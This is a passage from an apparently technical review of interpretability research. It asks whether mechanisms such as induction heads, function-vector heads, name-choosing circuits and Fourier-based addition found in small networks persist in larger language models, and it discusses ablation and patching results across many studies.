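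In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the corresponding word in another language when the model was translating. Another was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", in which the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. About 65% of its attention went to earlier lines of the correct type. These examples suggest that one mechanism can serve several functions, but the researchers didn't test whether deleting the heads made the model's translations or answers worse.

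The sixth argument is a more careful version of the continuity argument than most. The small and large models all went through the same sudden change, and their scores were similar to one another's both before and after it. Olsson and her co-authors ask at what size the mechanism changes, if it does, and why no measurement shows it. They also give the best reply to this argument. Larger models have more heads and can combine them in other ways, and above some size these other combinations might together matter more than induction heads.

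Their main measurement would probably miss such a change. After the sudden improvement, a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model had nearly the same in-context learning score. The larger model predicts tokens better at every position, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and the score only measures improvement after the fiftieth. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that the two models work the same way.

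### Deleting the heads in larger models

Olsson's team did not run deletion experiments on large models. Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran some on two mid-sized models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They tested few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains several solved examples followed by a new question. They ranked all the heads by the random-token test and replaced the output of each head in the top 1% or 3% with that head's average output. For comparison, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

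In one task, the model had to say whether a string of four letters repeats a pair, as "X H X H" does. With ten examples in the prompt, accuracy was as follows, where guessing gives 50%:

| | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Random 1% of heads removed | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Induction attention blocked in the top 1% | 65.3% | 72.1% |
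| Random 3% of heads removed | 79.7% | 84.1% |
| Top 3% of induction heads removed | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Induction attention blocked in the top 3% | 58.7% | 61.2% |

One per cent of Llama-3-8B's heads is only about ten. The rows on blocked attention are more informative than the rows on removed heads because they test a step of the proposed procedure. Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. This did about as much damage as removing the heads, and sometimes more, which suggests that the heads matter because of this attention pattern rather than something else they do.

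Removing induction heads also hurt performance on tasks other than literal copying. In one task, the model classified pairs of words by category, such as a fruit followed by an animal. No example in the prompt shared the query's fruit, so the model couldn't find the answer by exact match. Removing the 3% of heads with the highest induction scores cut Llama's accuracy from 99.4% to 69.4%, while removing random heads left it at 98.3%. On a more ordinary task, judging whether a sentence is subjective, removing the top 1% eliminated 64% of the benefit Llama got from ten examples, compared with 12% for random heads. The two researchers point out that such experiments show that induction heads contribute, but can't rule out other contributors.

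A year later, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion about few-shot learning. They studied 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters and compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode which task the examples demonstrate. Suppose a prompt pairs countries with their capitals. To find the function-vector heads, the researchers:

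1. average a head's output over many prompts for the task, which gives a vector ā;
2. shuffle the capitals in a new prompt, so that its examples no longer demonstrate the task;
3. replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with ā, and measure how much this helps the model to produce the right capital for the final country.

In symbols, the head's score on a shuffled prompt p̃ with correct answer y is

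S = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y],

where f(…)[y] is the model's output for y and a is the head's own output. A head with a high score supplies information about the task that the shuffled examples don't.

Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly different heads. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2% for both. But function-vector heads usually ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so deleting many induction heads also deletes some function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt therefore also deleted each kind while keeping the top 2% of the other.

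In models above 1 billion parameters, deleting induction heads in this way hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as deleting random heads, while deleting function-vector heads still did serious damage. The gap widened with size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally. Someone who studied only the 70-million-parameter model would have greatly overestimated the role of induction heads in few-shot learning at 7 billion. As Yin and Steinhardt say, this counts against strong versions of the universality hypothesis.

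Saved copies of the Pythia models suggest how the change comes about. Induction heads appeared at around training step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but no induction heads had started out as function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to a more effective mechanism that partly replaces it. They also consider whether these heads do both jobs at once. If so, deleting function-vector heads that show no sign of induction should do little harm, but it did substantial harm.

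### Two definitions of in-context learning

Yin and Steinhardt think they disagree with Olsson's team mainly because the two groups measured "in-context learning" differently. Olsson's team measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt measured accuracy on new questions after ten examples, and also computed Olsson's measure. In models above 345 million parameters, deleting induction heads affected Olsson's measure more than deleting function-vector heads did, though the gap narrowed as models grew. Deleting function-vector heads had the larger effect on few-shot accuracy. Induction heads can therefore be the main reason that later tokens are easier to predict and still matter little for learning a task from examples.

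The definitions can't explain the disagreement with Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that act as both induction and function-vector heads. This overlap may be only part of the explanation, because Crosbie and Shutova removed only the top 1% to 3% of heads by induction score, and most function-vector heads in Yin and Steinhardt's models ranked lower than that. The tasks may also matter, since labelling letter strings "Foo" or "Bar" depends heavily on comparing the query with the examples, whereas to name capital cities, a model that has already learned them only has to recognise the task. Repeating the deletions in Llama-3-8B while sparing its function-vector heads would help settle this, but neither pair of researchers did so.

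Induction heads can also become more elaborate. If a text mentions both San Antonio and San Francisco, the simple rule can't determine whether "Antonio" or "Francisco" should follow the next "San". In *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models*, Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on sequences of random tokens in which the right successor depends on the recent context. Induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right successor as the sequence went on, while those in earlier layers attended to all the possible successors.

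When Saanum and colleagues deleted a head that attends one token back in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, an induction head in the next layer still attended to successors but could barely pick out the right ones. The earlier head therefore seems to pass on information about the wider context as well as the previous token. Deleting all the induction heads they found reduced the two smaller models' performance to chance. The 3-billion-parameter model got much worse but stayed above chance, so it may have had another way of doing the task, or the search may have missed some of its induction heads.

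### The same steps in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, offer the best evidence that a multi-step procedure can persist as models grow. They looked for circuits in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points during training on 300 billion tokens. In models of up to 12 billion parameters, they also measured performance without looking for circuits. Models of different sizes tended to learn each of four simple tasks after similar amounts of text.

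They worked out the algorithm in detail for one task, choosing the right name ("Juana") when Kristi gives away the mango that Juana and Kristi found. The circuit has three steps:

1. Induction heads and duplicate-token heads respond to the second "Kristi".
2. S-inhibition heads (S stands for "subject") use this signal to steer later heads away from "Kristi".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Juana" and copy it to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

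Tigges and colleagues tested a link between steps by disrupting the heads thought to provide it. They divided the effect on the answer by the effect of disrupting every head that could have influenced the same step. A score of 100% would mean that the first group of heads accounts for the whole effect. Scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the final step, in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They stayed fairly stable from when the circuit formed until the end of training.

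Meanwhile, the heads that carried out the steps kept changing. In the 160-million-parameter model, whose performance held up throughout these changes, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Near the end of training, the model's main successor head, which promotes "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that function just as a head six layers later gained it.

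These results support the premise that mechanisms change gradually with size, over a range of about 17-fold. But the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads in its circuit, although larger ones did. Copy-suppression heads helped in Pythia but had hurt performance on the same task in an earlier analysis of GPT-2. Circuits tended to have more parts in larger models, with correlations between circuit size and model size of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. With a score of 50%, a larger model could also be using the familiar steps alongside others that nobody has identified. The team chose tasks that even small models can do, and studied a single family of models with the same architecture and training data. They think it quite possible that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, would give different results.

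Whether two such circuits count as the same depends on what one compares. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five respects in which they can match:

- **Function:** the parts do the same job.
- **Development:** they form at the same point in training.
- **Position:** they occupy the same layer, or the same relative depth.
- **Relations:** they interact with other parts in the same way.
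- **Configuration:** they correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations.

In Pythia's name circuit, function and relations largely persisted while the individual heads changed. Trott regards function as the only strict requirement for saying that two circuits do the same thing. For two circuits to run the same algorithm, position hardly matters, but the relations must also match, because an algorithm consists of steps that feed into one another in a particular way.

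Trott tried out two of the five on heads that attend to the previous token, the kind that the first step of induction requires. He compared nine versions of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The versions of a model differed only in their random seeds. For each head h, he averaged its attention A_h from each token to the one before, over a sentence of n tokens:

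R_h = (1/(n−1)) Σ_{i=2..n} A_h(i, i−1)

In all four sizes, strong previous-token attention emerged at around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. One curve fitted to every model accounted for 95% of the variation in the strongest head's score over training. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

The heads' positions matched much less well. Even among the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest head was in the third layer in some versions and the fourth in others. Trott measured only where heads attend, not whether they affect predictions. Similar timing is also weak evidence that the mechanisms are the same, because two different mechanisms could form at the same time if both depend on the same patterns in the training data.

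### Attention design and abrupt changes

In ordinary attention, each head has its own keys and values, the vectors that determine where it attends and what it reads there. In grouped-query attention, which saves memory, several heads share them. Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared Pythia models, which use the ordinary design, with Qwen2.5 models, which use the grouped one. The largest had 6.9 and 7 billion parameters. He deleted heads one after another, most important first, and counted how many it took to destroy 80% of a model's performance:

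| Model | Choosing a name | Repeating random tokens | Recalling facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | no working circuit | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 or 8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Venkatesh gives both figures for factual recall in the 0.5-billion-parameter model. How widely a circuit spreads across heads differs far more between the two families than between large and small models within a family, so attention design seems to affect it more than model size does.

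The Qwen models also changed abruptly with size. Deleting all the attention heads in the first layer cut factual accuracy by 36% at 0.5 billion parameters, but by 97% at 1.5 billion and 93% at 7 billion. The most important head moved from the fifth layer to the first. If this is a change in how the models recall facts, then a threefold increase in size within one family produced the kind of break that the continuity argument rules out.

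It may not be such a change. Every later layer depends on the first, so deleting a head there can ruin a task even if that head does little specific to the task. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head for choosing names was also in the first layer, which looks more like a general dependence on that layer than two separate circuits in it. Comparing the families is also difficult because removing one shared set of keys and values in Qwen2.5-7B disrupts seven heads at once, so the counts aren't quite comparable. Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data and other respects.

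The number of heads attributed to a circuit also depends on the method. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) finds 3 to 11 heads in the induction circuit of models from 124 million to about 1 billion parameters, with only 3 in Pythia-1B. Venkatesh had to remove 22 heads to disable induction in the slightly larger Pythia-1.4B. Until researchers agree on how to count heads, it will be hard to tell whether circuits spread across more of them as models grow.

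A more controlled comparison also suggests that design matters. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same text for the same number of steps, in versions matched to ordinary models of 360 million to 3 billion parameters. Some were ordinary transformers. Others started with few layers and gained more during training by duplicating existing ones, or ran the same block of layers more than once.

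In the main comparison, at 3 billion parameters, deleting induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy and the prediction of later tokens more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. In the grown model, duplicating layers had copied early induction heads into later parts. Function-vector heads also remained important. How a model gets its depth can therefore change how much it relies on a mechanism, even when its final depth and training text stay the same. Frontier models such as Kimi K3 differ from Pythia in design as well as size.

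### The largest models compared

Researchers have made a few interventions in models larger than InternLM2-20B. Crosbie and Shutova describe a 2023 experiment in which Hritik Bansal and colleagues removed up to 70% of the attention heads from OPT-66B with little loss of performance. The heads that mattered for in-context learning overlapped to some degree with those that scored high for induction, but Bansal's team didn't directly test how much the induction heads contributed. According to Venkatesh, another group found that standard circuit methods still worked on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, but the group only partly understood what the components it found did.

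The largest models in any of these comparisons have 70 and 72 billion parameters, and there the evidence concerns similarity, not circuits. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 reasoning problems to 16 models, starting at 1.5 billion parameters, and compared their activations. They used a score called centred kernel alignment:

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

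X and Y contain two models' activations, with one row per problem, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is near 1 if problems that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. Rotating either model's activations doesn't change the score.

The models' average similarity score was 0.875 in the layers before a probe could begin to predict whether the answer would be right, and 0.274 in the layers after that. Usama and Chang conclude that findings about early processing, including induction heads, should carry over from one model to another, but findings about reasoning in later layers probably won't.

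Their own controls weaken both halves of that conclusion. Untrained models with random weights scored 0.864 against one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models, so a high score can reflect a shared architecture without any learned mechanism. Low scores in the later layers are also hard to interpret. Those layers prepare outputs in vocabularies that differ between model families, which could make activations look different even where the procedure is the same.

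Usama and Chang also found that, on science questions and common misconceptions, models were more alike on problems that most of them got wrong. On school mathematics problems, however, models were more alike on those that most of them got right, with a score of 0.89 against 0.76 for the hard ones. Mathematics remained an exception when the comparison included the two largest models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct algorithms, so models that succeed have to use similar ones. This explanation was offered after the fact, and the small networks give a reason to doubt it, since networks that all added perfectly modulo 59 had learned several different procedures.

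## Arithmetic in mid-sized language models

Addition allows the most direct comparison between small and large networks. Researchers know roughly what the one-layer networks do at each stage, and general language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters can also add two-digit numbers without special training. If the continuity argument holds for any task, these models should use the same procedure as the one-layer networks.

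### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked for a trigonometric method of addition in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They gave each model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, where every number and every answer is a single token. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. They mostly analyzed GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters and simpler MLP layers than Llama.

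After GPT-J's first layer, the activations for different numbers contain strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. A wave with period 10 tracks the last digit, and one with period 2 tracks whether the number is odd or even. There is also a direction along which the numbers from 0 to 99 rise in nearly a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, so the two researchers modelled the activation for a number a as

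h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

The researchers fitted the matrix C to the activations. They included a period of 100 partly because it was strong in the data and partly because people write numbers in base 10.

They then used activation patching to test whether GPT-J relies on this helix. They ran the model on one sum, ran it again with a different first number, and replaced that number's activation in the second run with the helix's approximation of the activation from the first run. The table gives the largest increase, over all layers, in the model's score for the answer to the first sum. For comparison, they also patched in the full activation, an approximation using the nine directions in which the activations vary most (PCA), and an approximation using a polynomial with nine terms.

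| Task | Full activation | PCA | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |
| Remainder of a ÷ 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.88 |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 2.98 |

For addition, the helix recovers 86% of the effect of the full activation, compared with 74% for PCA. A helix fitted to the numbers in a scrambled order had no effect, so the formula isn't flexible enough to fit numbers in an arbitrary order. Deleting the helix from the first number's activation damaged addition about as much as deleting the whole activation.

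The helix did worse than PCA on three tasks: division, multiplication by 1.5, and solving x − a = 0. The last only requires the model to copy a, yet the helix recovers just 68% of the effect. GPT-J's representation of a number must therefore contain something the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in four steps:

1. It represents a and b as helices at their own token positions.
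2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last position.
3. MLP layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for a + b.
4. MLP layers 19 to 27, with a few attention heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The evidence for the second and fourth steps is good. Twenty of the model's 448 attention heads account for 84% of the heads' total effect, and most of them either carry the two inputs forward or write out the answer. The outputs of layers 14 to 18 fit the a + b helix increasingly well and affect the answer mainly through later layers. Layers 19 to 27 affect it more directly.

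How the third step works is unknown. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLP layers multiply sines and cosines, as the Clock algorithm does, but they couldn't isolate this computation. In small networks, this step distinguishes the Clock from the Pizza, so the evidence doesn't establish that GPT-J uses the Clock. Zhong and colleagues' check of whether confidence in the right answer depends on a − b would help distinguish the two. The broader claim that GPT-J converts two helices into a third is well supported. That claim is less secure for Llama-3.1-8B, where the a + b helix explains less of the computation, and Kantamneni and Tegmark think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

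The four periods also help to explain GPT-J's mistakes. Suppose the model scored each candidate answer to 27 + 15 as the Clock does, with equal weight on each circle:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **42** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **4.00** |
| 43 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 47 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
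| 52 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 142 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The answers 43 and 47 score far below 42, but 52 scores close to it because only the longest circle separates the two. When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was ten too low 45.7% of the time and ten too high 27.9% of the time. Forgotten carries don't explain this, since answers that were ten too low were no more common when the last digits added up to more than ten. The circles can't distinguish 42 from 142, so the model needs the straight-line component or a longer wave to tell them apart.

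The circles seem to help because a line alone would have to be extremely precise. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a line to GPT-J's number representations and added by moving along it. Although the fit was nearly perfect (an R² of 0.997), this method got under 20% of sums below 100 right, while GPT-J got over 80%.

### A bag of heuristics in the same models

A few months earlier, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B. They concluded that language models do arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, using "neither robust algorithms nor memorization". Their main figures are for Llama-3-8B, and they report similar results for the other three models.

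The researchers began with a circuit for addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using only problems that the model got right. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLP layers in the second half of the model produce the answer. When the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations, the circuit's faithfulness was 0.96 out of 1. This measure compares the right answer's score with the highest score, so it can be close to 1 even on a problem that the circuit gets wrong, and 0.96 is not the share of problems it got right.

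Within those later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for high faithfulness. Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem and found recognisable patterns. One neuron responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, it adds to the score of the correct answer, 158, as do neurons that respond to other properties of the problem. An automatic procedure compared each neuron with a list of such patterns and classified 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation as heuristics.

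Deleting all the neurons of one heuristic type reduced accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which that heuristic applies. Accuracy on other problems generally fell less. For each problem, the team also deleted neurons from several heuristics that should apply to it, which reduced accuracy much more than deleting the same number of neurons from heuristics that shouldn't apply. In Pythia, deleting 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, both at the end of training and at earlier points.

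On average, more heuristic neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, so its errors didn't come from a shortage of heuristics. But on the problems it got wrong, these neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support.

### One mechanism at two levels

Much of this disagreement is about how to describe the same kind of neuron. On the heuristic account, a neuron that is active whenever the answer ends in 2 implements the rule "the result leaves remainder 2 when divided by 10". On the helix account, the same neuron responds to the peak of a wave with period 10. A neuron that is most active for results between 150 and 180 could also be responding to the peak of a longer wave. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves in a, b and a + b to the inputs of the most important 1% of GPT-J's neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted values, the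 model kept about 75% of the performance that these neurons contributed.

The knockout experiments are compatible with both descriptions, because deleting a neuron that is active during only part of a wave's cycle will mostly affect the problems that fall in that part. The finding that many neurons add to an answer's score doesn't settle the question either, since the Clock also ends by adding up scores from several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues' account of modular addition, in which each neuron raises the scores of a group of candidate answers, could also describe a bag of heuristics, except that the groups fit together systematically.

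The two accounts do differ on compactness and order. The procedure is compact if a few periods generate its rules, but not if the rules are an assortment that training happened to find. If the model computes the sum as an intermediate quantity before it chooses an answer, the procedure also has an order that a bag of heuristics lacks. Nikankin and colleagues call the combination of heuristics unordered, although they also describe neurons that respond to one of the two numbers and pass information to later layers.

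The researchers acknowledge that they chose the categories of heuristic themselves. The 91% figure therefore shows that most of the neurons respond to patterns people can recognise, as we would also expect if the neurons carried out parts of a compact procedure.

The answer may also differ between operations. A model could easily have a compact procedure for adding and a looser collection of rules for dividing. About 45% of the important neurons for each operation were unique to it, and the helix fitted addition and subtraction much better than multiplication and division.

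### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) tested whether Llama-3.1-8B computes the sum as a separate step when it answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Earlier researchers had found that language models arrange the months in a circle and that small networks use circles to do modular addition, so Llama might start at August and rotate halfway around the circle. It could instead treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

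They tested months, weekdays, 24-hour times and ordinary addition. They used distributed alignment search to look for small sets of directions in the residual stream that hold the starting month, the number of months to add, and the answer. When they swapped only the starting month or only the number of months just before the MLP in layer 18, the model gave the predicted answer more than 93% of the time. Just after that MLP, they could swap the answer but no longer the starting month. The other tasks showed the same change at the same place, so this layer seems to combine the two inputs in all four tasks.

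They then patched activations between tasks. When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Patches of this kind produced the intended answer about as often as the model answers month questions correctly without intervention. Patching from addition into the other two tasks worked at least 40% of the time. In the opposite direction, they moved the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem, and the model answered 14. This worked in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, such as 114. Numbers that differ by 100 occupy the same position on all four of Kantamneni and Tegmark's circles, so one would expect this error from a model that represents numbers this way.

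The results for larger sums rule out a pure twelve-month rotation at this stage. On a twelve-month circle, three months and fifteen months after the starting point are the same point. When Feucht and colleagues patched questions whose sums were 3 and 15 into addition problems, the model gave different numbers, although the answer to both questions is March. The model often computed the right sum even when its final answer was wrong. Patching questions it had answered incorrectly, such as "twenty months after October", into an addition problem produced the correct sum (30 in this example) 63% of the time.

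The model's accuracy fits this explanation too. It answered all the questions about months correctly when the sum was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the answer wrapped around into the next year. If the model were using a rotation, passing December should be no harder than passing June, because a rotation has no starting point.

To see how the model adds, the team looked for neurons in layer 18's MLP that write mainly to the directions holding the answer to ordinary addition. They chose a cutoff by eye and found 28, about 0.2% of the layer's neurons. The table shows the model's accuracy when they set either these neurons or all the others in that MLP to zero.

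| Task | Intact model | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, up to 7 days ahead | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months, up to 12 ahead | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
| Hours, up to 24 ahead | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Addition, numbers up to 100 | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

These are impressive results for so few neurons, especially since the researchers selected them using only addition. The neurons also mattered when the researchers reworded the questions. But removing them leaves accuracy well above guessing, so other parts of the model must contribute.

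The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group's outputs add up to a vector pointing to the sum's position on a circle with that period. For "four hours after 18:00", the period-5 neurons together point to 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5. Removing just the two period-2 neurons moved probability from the right month to its neighbours, as expected if they encode whether the sum is odd or even.

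Some of the neurons also suggest how the model might carry out the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate. Each neuron in Llama's MLP layers multiplies two quantities that it reads from the residual stream. On the question about hours, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a quantity that depends mainly on the starting time by one that depends mainly on the number of hours to add, which is the kind of product the Clock needs. On ordinary addition, though, all 28 neurons mix the two numbers in both quantities, so it's unclear whether the Clock's formula describes what they do.

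These experiments refute the extrapolation from small networks that a language model with a circular representation of months will use it for modular addition. Llama has such a representation but doesn't add on the circle. This makes sense because Llama had already learned to add ordinary numbers and could reuse that for months, while a network trained only to add modulo 113 has no other arithmetic to draw on.

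The same experiments support the more general extrapolation that training leads language models to compact procedures over intermediate quantities. Llama computes a sum, represents it with Fourier features like those in the small networks, and passes it to later layers that can turn it into a number, a month or a time. A bag of heuristics that directly promoted number tokens could not produce "February" from 6 + 8. This is the best evidence so far that the causal claim holds for addition in a mid-sized model. It also favours interpreting the heuristic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues found in a closely related model as parts of an ordered procedure.

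It also suggests why Sutter, Yao and their co-authors found no carry that Llama-3.1-8B uses. Adding angles on a circle of period 100 gives the last two digits of a sum without a separate carrying step.

The explanation is incomplete in places. The researchers studied one model and didn't work out how its later layers convert 14 to February. When they moved a weekday question into an addition problem, the result was four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1, and they say they don't understand how Llama numbers the days. They also had to make the Fourier features ten times stronger than normal to steer the model to a chosen sum, which suggests that these features alone don't determine the answer.

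### Shared waves without a shared algorithm

Many other models represent numbers with waves. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) compared the input embeddings of eight models from the OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Phi 4 families. All eight had the same 63 strongest frequencies in their number embeddings. They did not agree in this way on a random sample of other tokens. This looks like a case of universality.

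Similar frequencies can arise without any useful structure, however. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, measured waves in the embeddings e(n) of the numbers from 0 to N − 1 with the Fourier transform,

F_ν = (1/√N) Σₙ e(n) e^(−2πiνn),

where a spike at ν = 1/T indicates a pattern that repeats every T numbers. They found spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, in several other kinds of language model, and in word embeddings from before ChatGPT. The spikes even appeared when they replaced each number's embedding with a count of how often it occurs in the training text. People use round numbers more than others, so the counts themselves repeat every ten numbers, and no model is needed to produce the pattern.

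To find out which embeddings carry usable information, they trained linear probes to recover a number's remainder after division by T. For a transformer with about 300 million parameters, a probe identified the last digit (T = 10) about 87% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The probe did no better than guessing for an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, trained on the same text, even though the LSTM's spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

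Fu and colleagues prove that a probe needs some power at period T or its multiples in frequency to beat guessing, but that no amount of such power guarantees success. Their proof uses embeddings on a line. Write n = r + 10m, where r is the last digit, and let

e(n) = A·r + B·m.

If B is tiny, the numbers that end in 2 form a tight cluster, well separated from those that end in 3. If A and B are both 1, the numbers 6, 15, 24, 33, 42, 51 and 60 all land on the same point, although each ends in a different digit. The spike at period 10 is the same size in both cases because it depends on the average position of the numbers that share a last digit, and the distances between those averages don't change.

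Shared frequencies are thus very weak evidence of a shared algorithm. The evidence for GPT-J and Llama goes beyond frequencies, because researchers also changed or removed the waves and saw the answers change. Štefánik and colleagues also have stronger evidence than frequencies. Their probes recovered numbers from the middle layers of six models reading ordinary text, usually with over 90% accuracy, including numbers that the probes hadn't seen in training. According to Fu and colleagues, probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 work almost perfectly on models from 124 million to 671 billion parameters. That is a far wider range of sizes than any circuit study covers, but the result shows only that the models represent numbers in a usable form, not what they do with them.

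Fu and colleagues also trained 300-million-parameter transformers only on addition. When the numbers had up to nine digits, split into three-digit tokens, every training run learned clear representations with periods 2, 5 and 10. When each number and answer fitted in a single token, the representations varied with the random seed and the optimiser (the rule for updating the weights), and one run never generalised.

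They explain the difference by pointing out that splitting long numbers into tokens turns addition into modular addition. Each three-digit token of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000,

where a and b are the matching tokens of the two numbers. Single-token addition contains no such modular problem and allows many different solutions. This is a good reason to expect something like the small networks' methods in models that add long numbers, and also a warning that a change as minor as the tokeniser can alter what a network learns.

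Štefánik and colleagues found that, in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on numbers in ordinary text also worked on bare mathematical expressions, but probes trained on bare expressions did poorly on ordinary text. Nearly all experiments on addition circuits use bare expressions such as "27+15=", so their results may not apply when a model adds two prices in a paragraph.

### Estimating the carry

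Adding two numbers below 100 also avoids the main difficulty of long addition. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to compute, before it writes each digit, whether the columns to the right will produce a carry. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B, which gives every digit its own token, handles this when it adds three ten-digit numbers.

They propose that the model estimates how much the columns to the right contribute and then rounds down. If r_j is the sum of the digits in the column j places to the right, the contribution is

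Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

and the carry is the whole-number part of Φ. In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11. For the hundreds digit, Φ is therefore 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, and the carry is 1. The hundreds column adds up to 5, so the digit is 6, which is right because the total is 651.

On this account, the model has only a noisy estimate of Φ. Noise does no harm when Φ is 1.51, but when it is 0.98, a small error can turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and δ is the part of Φ after the decimal point, the chance of an error is

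P(error) = Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. Errors should cluster where Φ is close to a whole number and be rare in between. Off-by-one errors followed this pattern, and a curve with σ at about 0.05 explained 80% of the variation in the error rate. With that amount of noise, the chance of an error is about 34% when Φ is 0.98 and practically zero when it is 1.51.

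Probes on the last layer gave further evidence that the carry is the weak point. The team computed each digit from the outputs of two probes, one for the column sum and one for the carry. Replacing the carry probe's output with the true carry raised accuracy from 86.7% to 96.0%, whereas replacing the column-sum probe's output with the true sum raised it only to 90.5%.

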